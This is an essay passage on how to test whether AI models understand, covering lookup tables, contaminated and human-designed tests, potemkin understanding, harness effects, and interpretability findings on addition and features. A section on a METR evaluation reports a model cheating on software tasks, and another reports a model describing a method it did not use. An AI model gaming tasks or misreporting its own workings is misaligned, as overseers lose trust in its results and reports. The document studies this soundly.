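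He also compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its first line. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. A pupil could prepare for the first question, but the second depends on the answer to the first, so preparing for it is much harder.

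### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that has a stored reply to every question, an idea Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had proposed in 1956. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in, say, an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and prints the next line.

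Suppose the judge asks whether the man ate the burnt hamburger. The machine finds that question in its table and prints "No." If the judge then asks "Why not?", the machine looks up the entry containing the first question, its own reply and the new question, and prints "It was burnt to a crisp." Because every entry contains the whole conversation so far, the machine can even answer "What did I ask you first?"

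Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking when they chose the replies. Hardly anyone disagrees, not even functionalists, who can point out that nothing in the machine keeps track of what happened in the restaurant. Each reply is stored separately, so if someone changed the entry about whether the man ate to "Yes", the machine would still say in other conversations that he went home hungry.

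The example shows that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers, and not only on whether they are right, however many it gives. The example doesn't support Searle's claim that no program is enough for understanding, because a program that works out its answers lacks the feature that makes the table look stupid. Block concluded only that some inner structures don't produce intelligence, and left open how many others might.

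One could still say that the table's answers are evidence of the programmers' intelligence, just as a letter shows that its writer knows English even though the paper it is written on does not. Good answers nearly always come from understanding somewhere, so an examiner also has to find out whether that understanding belongs to the system giving the answers.

### The size of the table

Suppose a conversation has room for 1,000 characters, which is less than 200 words, and the keyboard has 30 keys. Each of the 1,000 places can hold any of the 30 characters, so the number of possible strings is

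30<sup>1000</sup> = 10<sup>1000 × log₁₀ 30</sup> ≈ 10<sup>1477</sup>.

The observable universe contains some 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If every atom could store one string, the full list would need about 10<sup>1397</sup> universes.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, which the programmers could leave out. Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character of English carries only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, because English is so predictable. On that estimate there are about 2<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>301</sup>, plausible strings. The programmers could also store just one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half the characters, that leaves 2<sup>500</sup> entries, or roughly 10<sup>150</sup>, still far more than the number of atoms.

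Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but he argued that it only had to be conceivable because he was attacking a theory of what intelligence is. That is a good reply as far as the theory is concerned. But someone who wants to know whether an actual machine understands can ignore explanations of its answers that would require a machine too large to fit in the universe.

### What a small enough machine must be doing

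The computer scientist Hector Levesque used limits on the size of a rule book to argue against Searle in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagined a summation room, in which a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and uses a book to find their totals. A book that listed every possible problem would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, so it couldn't exist. A short book could give the sums of single digits and explain how to work through the columns from right to left, carrying digits. Someone who memorized it would get every total right, but according to Levesque, he would also have learnt to add.

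Searle answered the systems reply by saying that the operator could memorize the entire ledger and still understand no Chinese. This assumes there could be a book that someone could memorize and use to produce perfect Chinese without learning the language. Levesque argues that no such book is possible for addition, where it is much clearer what the book would have to contain, and that Searle has given no reason to think one is possible for Chinese.

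Levesque's argument is convincing about addition as a skill but less so about understanding, because a person could learn the short book as rules for unfamiliar shapes and never realize that the shapes stood for amounts. Searle would say the operator is in exactly this situation. Levesque also has to assume that every working book of manageable size teaches something we would call adding, although a system might get the totals by steps quite unlike those children learn at school.

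The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended Turing's test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In an interactive proof, you become convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose a cook claims that she can tell beef patties from lentil patties by taste. You toss a coin each time to decide which to give her. If she is only guessing, her chance of getting twenty right in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. With more trials, you can make the chance of a mistake as small as you like, though you never prove her claim as a logician would.

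Shieber argued that a judge can rule out a lookup table in the same way. Any table that fits into the universe covers a vanishingly small share of the long conversations the judge might have, so if he chooses his remarks unpredictably, he will soon make one the table has no entry for. Even a table that had a reply to 99 per cent of possible remarks at every turn would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 500 of them. A machine that keeps passing Turing's test is therefore almost certainly producing its replies in a more general and compact way. This isn't logically certain, but Shieber thought the remaining doubt too small to matter in practice.

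This restores much of the test's force against Block, but not against Searle, whose operator already uses general rules and scratch paper. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends a view that closely connects understanding with having a compact way of producing good answers. On this view, people understand something when they have a simple model of it that predicts a lot. The astronomer Tycho Brahe's huge collection of observations had little predictive structure, while Newton's theory was simple and predicted a lot. Many deep learning systems fall into a third category, "opaque" understanding, because they predict well using models too large for anyone to easily inspect or teach.

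Language models are not Block's machine. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that training produces a compressed approximation of which words tend to follow which, not a table of ready-made replies. Most of what a model writes recombines patterns from many sources. But models can also reproduce passages from their training data, especially famous ones, which is a problem when the examiner's questions are famous too.

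### Leaked questions and unintended cues

Shieber's argument requires an unpredictable judge, but most tests of AI systems are fixed lists of questions. A table needs only 500 entries to answer a list of 500 questions. Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, because the model may be repeating answers it has seen.

Psychologists' tests of "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others think, are a good example. In a classic false-belief task, a child watches a character put something in one place and leave. Somebody then moves it. The child passes by saying that the character will look in the old place. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review studies that gave such tasks to GPT-4. In 2024 it matched human performance on existing tests, but those tests had probably been in its training data. Other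 researchers wrote new ones from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. In another study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. Its apparent ability was therefore smaller on new questions, but it didn't disappear. GPT-4 is now an old model, so we can infer little about its successors from these scores, but writing new questions is still the obvious way to deal with tests that may be in the training data.

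New questions don't always help. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums, and a commission that investigated him in Berlin in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans did well only when both were true. He was responding to tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number.

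Hans could have correctly answered sums that nobody had ever written down, since he wasn't remembering the answers. Pfungst found him out by changing something that makes no difference to anyone who can do arithmetic. This method is more general than writing new questions, but the examiner has to guess which irrelevant detail the system might be using.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found something similar by having models write out the rules behind their answers to abstract puzzles. Many of these rules were correct but were not the ones the puzzles' designers intended. In the puzzles about three-dimensional arrangement, such unintended rules accounted for about 71 per cent, and few of the models' rules mentioned three dimensions. They relied instead on shallower features such as density. Scoring only the answers would have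 credited the models with grasping the concept in all these cases. One weakness of the method is that the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

### Tests made for people

An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject. This is usually enough for pupils because examiners know what mistakes people tend to make. Hardly any pupil means something like quus by "plus", so a dozen sums can usually show whether a pupil can add. A system that isn't human might make mistakes no pupil would make, and a test that is valid for pupils might not detect them.

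In 2023, Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on altered versions of standard false-belief tasks. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the original version, but after changes like this it often still attributed the false belief to the person. A child who had understood the first story would be unlikely to make that mistake about the second.

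But a failure can be as hard to interpret as a success. According to Keller and Eisenmann, other researchers examined such errors in 2025 and found that many disappeared when the story stated that people can see what is in a transparent bag. The models may have been able to track beliefs but failed to connect "transparent" with seeing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as the difference between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on one occasion. A child may fail a false-belief task because she misunderstands the wording. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons can also be unfair when human participants get instructions and practice rounds and the model gets neither.

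A test designed for humans sometimes measures something else when researchers give it to a model. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) includes an experiment on how well respondents estimate the share of others who would answer as they do. People tend to overestimate this share. The model seemed to have the opposite bias, with estimates 3.8 to 18.5 points too low. But this apparent bias arose because the experiment treated repeated samples from the same model as the population. Nearly all the samples gave the same answer, while the model's estimates were closer to what one would expect of a human group.

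### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turned the worry about human tests into a definition and tried to measure it. They define an interpretation of a concept, such as "haiku", as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text, whether a definition or a poem, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can show whether a person has the correct interpretation. For example, someone who thinks that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition.

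Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest set of questions that can do this a keystone set, *S*. If *F<sub>h</sub>* is the set of interpretations that human beings have, then:

- For any *f* in *F<sub>h</sub>*, if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every question *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A model may have an interpretation that no human has. It can then answer every question in *S* correctly even though *f* ≠ *f*\*. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. In the main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

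The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how well they used the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
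| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because a model that guesses will be right half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task, so a score of 1 means the model did no better than guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to classify it as one or the other. The classification contradicted the original output in about 11 per cent of cases overall, but in about 32 per cent for GPT-4o and only 1 or 2 per cent for o3-mini. In another experiment, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. About 31 per cent of the grades were wrong. The researchers concluded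 that the models often have conflicting ideas of a concept, not just a consistent but mistaken one.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorize definitions they can't apply. It points out that the study had no human comparison group, so nobody knows a typical student's potemkin rate. It also argues that doubling the figures makes them look worse, and halves them all to compensate. But in the main results only the classification rate had been doubled, so the 40 per cent error rates should stand. The post still expects people to be wrong less often than 20 to 30 per cent of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly.

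Clinical evidence supports the objection about people. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites research on patients who can correctly identify what other people believe but fail to use this to predict what those people will do. So humans can also know something without being able to apply it, and Mancoridis and colleagues go too far when they describe this condition as irreconcilable with any human's answers.

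Their definition also treats any slip as a failure to understand. A poet who knows exactly what a haiku is might miscount the syllables of one line. Her answers would then not match *f*\*, although nobody would say that she had misunderstood the concept. Some of the tasks, such as constructing a game in which one player has a dominant strategy, require calculation as well as understanding, so some errors there could be slips. Slips are a less convincing explanation for the classification errors, since someone who can define a concept should usually recognize a case of it. The study therefore shows that a correct definition from these models was much weaker evidence that they could use the concept than examiners usually assume, but it doesn't show that the models understood nothing.

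### Newer models

The models in that study have since been overtaken. Several studies from 2026 look for similar gaps in newer ones.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on definitions from an international standard. They made subtly false versions of 4,618 definitions by deleting a phrase or swapping key words, then had the models judge both versions. Most models caught the false definitions with high accuracy but also rejected many true ones, sometimes making up faults. The researchers had expected the opposite. If they had used only false definitions, a program that always answered "incorrect" would have got full marks.

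Some of the false definitions could also be recognized from their wording alone. Without the words "of a neural network", the standard's definition of a hyperparameter becomes "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained", in which "it" no longer refers to anything sensible. A model could reject this for its bad English without knowing what a hyperparameter is, much as Hans could get a sum right without doing arithmetic.

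In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 400 requests for advice from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious options. In one, a student in the United States can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advice to apply for an emergency visa is useless to her. The people asking don't state such constraints outright, so the model has to infer them. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5, both for grasping the situation and for giving advice the person could act on. Every model scored lower on the second, by 24 per cent on average. For the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, the drop was only 5 per cent, from 4.41 to 4.17, while the four weakest lost between 28 and 37 per cent. Part of the drop may reflect stricter marking, since the two scores measure different things, but that wouldn't explain why the drop is so much smaller for the strongest model.

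*KLEAR* (2026) separates knowledge from its use more directly, with sets of Korean questions that require the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. Failure to apply knowledge accounted for 37.3 per cent of three Korean models' errors on the easiest questions and 76.9 per cent on the hardest. Supplying the missing knowledge fixed most errors at the middle level, but the tested models still answered only 62.7 to 94.3 per cent of the hardest questions correctly.

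So newer models can still know something and fail to use it, though the gap seems smaller in the best of them. These studies measured different things than Mancoridis and colleagues did, so they can't show how much potemkin rates have changed.

### One model, two scores

Even when a test's questions are unfamiliar, the score has to be interpreted. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI agent gets no instructions and has to find out the rules and the goal by exploring (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different results on it, both from the organization that runs the benchmark.

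The difference was in the harness, the software that connects a model to a game and determines what it can keep from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

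The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect that July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level.

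Someone who accepts the systems reply, and so credits understanding to the whole system, should say that ARC Prize tested two systems that share a model. The Standard harness score is the one to use for comparing different companies' models, because the harness is the same for all of them. TNW admits that its launch coverage was wrong to compare Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. The adapter may be fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Making them rely on a few notes would lower their scores too, without showing that they understood the games any less.

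The same test also gives some evidence of how Astra got its answers. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person. A system that tried moves at random until something worked would have needed far more. ARC Prize also observed that Astra represented the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. Shieber's argument leads us to expect this sort of compact, general method.

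Lin concludes that researchers should evaluate the configuration people use, including its prompts, tools and memory, rather than the bare model. In his medical example, the configuration also includes the people. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial, the doctor and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then combined the two assessments. Doctors working this way were 82 to 85 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for those with conventional resources.

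### One evaluation, three scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and it couldn't settle on a result.

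R&D World gives the three estimates. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which put the horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes put it above 270 hours, where the tasks no longer give reliable readings. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed much of the data on long tasks, so the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement of what the model could do.

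We can't choose between these figures by gathering more statistics, because they measure different things. A pupil who breaks into a filing cabinet and copies the answers to an algebra test has shown some ability, possibly a lot, but not in algebra. Counting cheating as failure is right if we want to know how often the model does what the task was meant to require. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats might also have been able to work out the answer. To find out, we have to set the task again with the answers out of reach.

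### A better battery of tests

A good examiner would combine several kinds of question so that a system couldn't pass them all with one shortcut. The questions could, for example, be about an invented town, Orrin, where diners pay only for the food they leave on their plates.

| Part | Task | Right answer | Shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New item | A man's hamburger arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without touching it. What does he owe? | The full price | Repeating the usual story, in which an angry diner pays nothing |
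| Varied wording | Tell the story again with a satisfied woman who finishes every crumb | Nothing | Matching "hamburger" and "Orrin" to "the full price" |
| Use | Write the bill for a table of three who left all, half and none of their food | Full price, half price, nothing | Reciting the rule without being able to apply it |
| Explanation | Why do restaurants in Orrin serve such enormous portions? | They earn money only from leftovers | Calculating bills without seeing what follows from the rule |
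| Correction | Find the mistake in a bill that charges someone for an empty plate | Remove the charge | Accepting whatever looks like an ordinary bill |

The new items should be unpublished, and ideally the examiner should make some up during the test, as Turing's examiner did. The rewordings should include some that change the correct answer, like Ullman's transparent bag, and some that don't, like a different name for the town. The questions about use and correction should include correct bills as well as wrong ones, or a system that finds fault with everything will do well.

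Tests of understanding need to score explanation and use separately. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) scores models on how well they explain unfamiliar physics and how accurately they predict what will happen. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on explanation, 0.61 and 0.59, but GPT-5.5's prediction error was smaller, at 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. A model can also pick up explanations from other people's writing more easily than correct predictions about a newly invented world.

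Correcting someone else's errors is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7 per cent of the questions correctly, as judged by a much stronger model, but the stronger model agreed with 95.3 per cent of its verdicts on answers. Recognizing a mistake can take much less ability than avoiding one. Models seem to find it harder to notice their own mistakes, which they must do before they can correct them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models work with invented laws, such as force equals mass times velocity, and then assess their own work. When they had failed at an earlier stage, they overlooked the failure in 5 of 6 trials with that law, and in 7 of 9 and 10 of 15 trials with two others, though these numbers are small.

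People should take the same tests as the model, with the same instructions and access to notes. Some will state Orrin's rule correctly and then charge the woman with the empty plate. If people make this mistake about as often as the model does, it is no reason to deny that the model understands while granting that people do.

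## What inner workings can show

Even if a person and a model make the same mistakes about Orrin's restaurant bills, they may work the bills out in quite different ways. An examiner can look inside the model, which she can't easily do with the person. Searle thought people would stop crediting a machine with understanding once they knew it ran a program. But Simon and Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that a machine's understanding is easier to establish than a person's, because people can see how the machine works.

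### Explaining and explaining away

The discovery Searle had in mind is that a humanlike robot's behaviour came from a formal program and that "the actual causal properties of the physical substance were irrelevant". An engineer can confirm that the robot runs a program by looking inside, but she can't confirm that its causal properties are irrelevant to understanding. A running chip has causal properties, and the dispute is about whether the ones that carry out the program are enough for understanding.

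Searle may also have been wrong about how people would react, though their reactions wouldn't settle what they ought to conclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his prediction would have to hold even for someone who discovered, after years of marriage, that their spouse was an android. It also mentions a television episode, described by Steven Pinker, in which the main character begins a romance with an android despite knowing from the start what it is.

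Finding out how a result is produced sometimes shows that a supposed ability isn't real, and sometimes explains how a real ability works. Suppose a stage mind-reader names the card you are thinking of, and you then learn that an assistant behind you saw the card and signalled to him. The signals account for his right answers without any mind-reading, so we should expect him to fail if the assistant goes home. But when biologists found that bats steer in the dark by listening for echoes of their own cries, they explained an ability that bats really have.

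Other people had done the thinking for Clever Hans and Block's lookup table, as they had for the mind-reader. Learning that a system runs a program doesn't by itself show that other people did its thinking, because some programs look up stored answers and others work them out.

The case of Dennett's Martians suggests that explaining behaviour at a lower level doesn't by itself show that nothing understands. Ray Kurzweil made a similar point in 2002 by applying Searle's argument to the brain. The brain works by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and by other processes that are just as meaningless in themselves.

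Searle would answer that the steps in a brain matter because of their actual properties, not "the formal shadow cast by the sequence of synapses". People also know that they understand things before anyone looks inside their heads, so finding neurons there can't overturn that knowledge. This reply is reasonable, but it means that having a known mechanism doesn't itself count against the robot. Searle's objection is still the Chinese room argument, which opening up the robot doesn't strengthen.

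### Simon and Eisenstadt

Simon and Eisenstadt's case that machines can understand uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between a word's extension and its intension. The extension of "hamburger" is all the hamburgers there are, and its intension is whatever determines which things count as hamburgers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argued that understanding a word means using its intension, and that anyone can see real computer programs doing this. Their programs learned intensions by associating words with things they detected through sensory input. Simon and Eisenstadt concluded that it is "easier to establish that a machine exhibits understanding" than that a human does.

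Suppose a woman and a machine each spend an afternoon putting hamburgers on one tray and pies on another. Nobody can be sure what the woman will do with a soya patty in a bun, because her past choices fit more than one idea of what a hamburger is. Simon and Eisenstadt cited Quine on this kind of uncertainty about people. But an engineer can read the test that the machine applies and work out what it would do with the soya patty. This is an advantage because the engineer can do the same for any other item, including those that nobody has tried.

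In an earlier paper, *Human and machine interpretation of expressions in formal systems*, Simon and Eisenstadt (1998) compared people and machines using a computer version of a proof of Gödel's theorem, which says that certain formal systems contain statements they can neither prove nor disprove. They argued that a person must have a suitable semantics to recognize that the proof shows this, and they found no difference between the processes that people and machines need to do so. But they analysed what the task requires, which does not show what happens in a mathematician's head.

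In his review of the book that contains their 2002 chapter, Rapaport credits them with precise tests of understanding, such as translating and answering questions. But he is underwhelmed by their claim that someone had already programmed a computer to understand ordinary language, because each of their three programs carried out only part of a theory of how to do so. He still calls this progress. Reading a program can show that a machine has a certain procedure for sorting hamburgers, but Searle makes the more basic objection that having a procedure is not enough for understanding.

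Simon and Eisenstadt also had in mind programs that people could read, but nobody writes a language model's procedures line by line. Keller and Eisenmann explain the difficulty using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Engineers understand the chips a language model runs on very well, know the mathematical operations that turn its input into output, and chose its training objective. Yet they can't predict much of what the model does from this, because training has set billions of numbers inside it and nobody knows what most of them are for.

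Someone could therefore know every line of a model's code and every number in it, and still not know how it adds. Similarly, knowing that Searle's robot "runs a formal program" would reveal little about the procedures it uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures by working backwards from a trained network's internal activity.

### From remembered sums to a method

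In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small networks on sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a dial with 113 marks, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 makes 7, because 120 is one full turn and 7 more. Training gave the networks the answers to only some of the 12,769 possible sums.

At first, a model trained on sums correctly answers the ones it has seen and does badly on the rest. After a long period in which it seems to only memorize, it starts getting the unseen sums right too. Researchers call this change grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

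Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network ends up with:

1. It turns each number into an angle. On a dial with 113 marks, 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn and 20 becomes 20/113.
2. It combines the two angles using rules from trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The result is 120/113 of a turn, which points to the same place as 7/113.
3. It favours the answer whose own angle matches best, which is 7.

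The marks for 7 and 8 are very close together on such a dial, so a small error could produce the wrong answer. The network avoids this problem by using several dials that turn at different speeds, so that answers that are close together on one dial are further apart on another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight speeds. They checked whether the network relied on these speeds by removing particular ones from its internal signals and looking at the effect on its answers.

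They then followed the method through training and found three phases. The network memorizes answers, then builds the dials, and finally clears away what it memorized. Its scores on new sums jump only during the cleanup, even though its workings change gradually. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general method is already there before the jump, but the memorized answers interfere with it.

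This separates stored answers from computed ones. The network gives the same right answers to its training sums before and after the change, and it runs on the same code. Only the numbers set by training differ. An examiner could eventually tell the two stages apart by testing the network on new sums, but during the middle phase it would fail her test even though a general method was forming inside it.

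The study refutes the idea that a trained network can only store and repeat what it has seen. The network may still not understand numbers, just as someone who has memorized Levesque's short book may not know that its shapes stand for amounts.

Other networks do the same sums differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes that changing the training settings can change the method a network learns. An even simpler type of network used half as many speeds as there are numbers, which would be 56 for a dial with 113 marks. The paper looks for a single abstract method behind these variations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a network that generates images also changed from memorizing to computing, and that it also used repeating patterns and trigonometry to add.

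Multiplication was a puzzle for longer. Networks learned to multiply on such a dial, but they seemed to use every speed at once, and researchers took this for a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the method looked messy because of the mathematical tool researchers chose. A tool suited to multiplication shows that the same networks convert it into addition. On a dial with seven marks, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. On this dial, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so to multiply them you add the exponents and get 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. (In ordinary arithmetic the answer is 12, which wraps around to 5.) So when researchers fail to find an orderly method inside a network, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

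### How a model adds 36 and 59

A network that does only one kind of sum is much easier to analyze than one that also writes letters and summarizes contracts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose language model the company had released the year before. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method. They replaced parts of a model with components that were trained to imitate those parts but were easier to interpret. These components consist of "features", each of which tends to become active in response to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers could then diagram which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced an answer.

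When the model added 36 and 59, the diagram showed two routes running side by side:

| Stage | Rough route | Exact route |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One is near 36 and the other near 60 | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Adding | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Combining the two | 95 | 95 |

The exact route depends on a memorized table of one-digit sums, which most people also use. A hundred pairs of final digits are enough for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so the model doesn't have to store the answer to each sum. It computes the answer using the stored one-digit sums, so a single answer here involves both memory and method, which were clearly distinct in the small network.

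The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text with no sums. In one case, the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps the model add wherever addition is needed, rather than just recognizing arithmetic exercises.

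The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the diagram for the longer conversation again showed the two routes. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, whereas it learned to add through whatever changes in its workings improved its predictions. These are separate abilities, so the model's explanation need not draw on the workings it uses to add.

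A model's explanation of its answer may therefore show that it can state a correct method, but not which method it used. The same doubt applies to a model's reports about whether it understands something. People have this problem too, but a cricketer who can't say how he judged a catch may admit it, while the model gave a fluent and specific account of a method it hadn't used.

### Three levels of understanding

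Many sceptics think of a language model as an enormous counting machine. On this view, it prints "dog" after "The best pet is a" because "dog" followed those words more often than "cat" did in its training text. Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings about models' inner workings make this picture increasingly hard to defend. Keller and Eisenmann agree that a simple training objective doesn't show that a model's workings are simple.

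Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common among philosophers who write about knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions and appearances of one thing | "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge |
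| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | Many separate facts and one rule behind them | Thousands of clock sums and the method of turning dials |

Their main evidence for the conceptual level comes from a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active in response to mentions of the bridge in various languages, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and pictures of it. To check that it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general, the researchers looked at what activated it most strongly and found only the Golden Gate Bridge. They also found millions of other features, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries and even wormholes.

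Beckmann and Queloz see that this isn't enough, because any system that predicts text well will contain states that correlate with things in the world, and a correlation doesn't make a state *about* anything. They therefore adopt a stricter standard from other philosophers, that a feature must help cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains its success. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the bridge feature affects the model's behaviour by forcing it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge and mentioned its "beautiful orange color".

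This shows that the feature can control what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the feature explains the model's success, because the experiment produced only a strange mistake. Putting ten times the usual salt in a soup makes it taste of salt, but doesn't show what the salt was doing in the original recipe. The evidence would be better if switching the feature off left the model unable to answer questions about the bridge.

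Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to this. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found that it used the same core features in all three languages. They could then change one part of the task at a time. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot", in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "opposite" made it give a synonym instead.

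In this model, much of the same machinery handles both languages, although English remains something of a default. Searle's operator has no such overlap between his two languages. Searle could say that the model understands neither language, but he couldn't support this by comparing how it handles the two, as he does with the operator.

For the second level, a model has to keep facts about the world and not just likely strings of words. Anthropic's researchers studied what Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it lacks a fact. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it couldn't find a record of him. Features for "can't answer" seem to be active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them, which is why the model could answer "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers forced the "known answer" features on, the model made up a sport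 for Batkin.

The same mechanism may explain some ordinary mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because his name was familiar. People also mistake familiarity for knowledge, but in the model, researchers could weaken these features. When they weakened them enough, the model answered that it didn't know.

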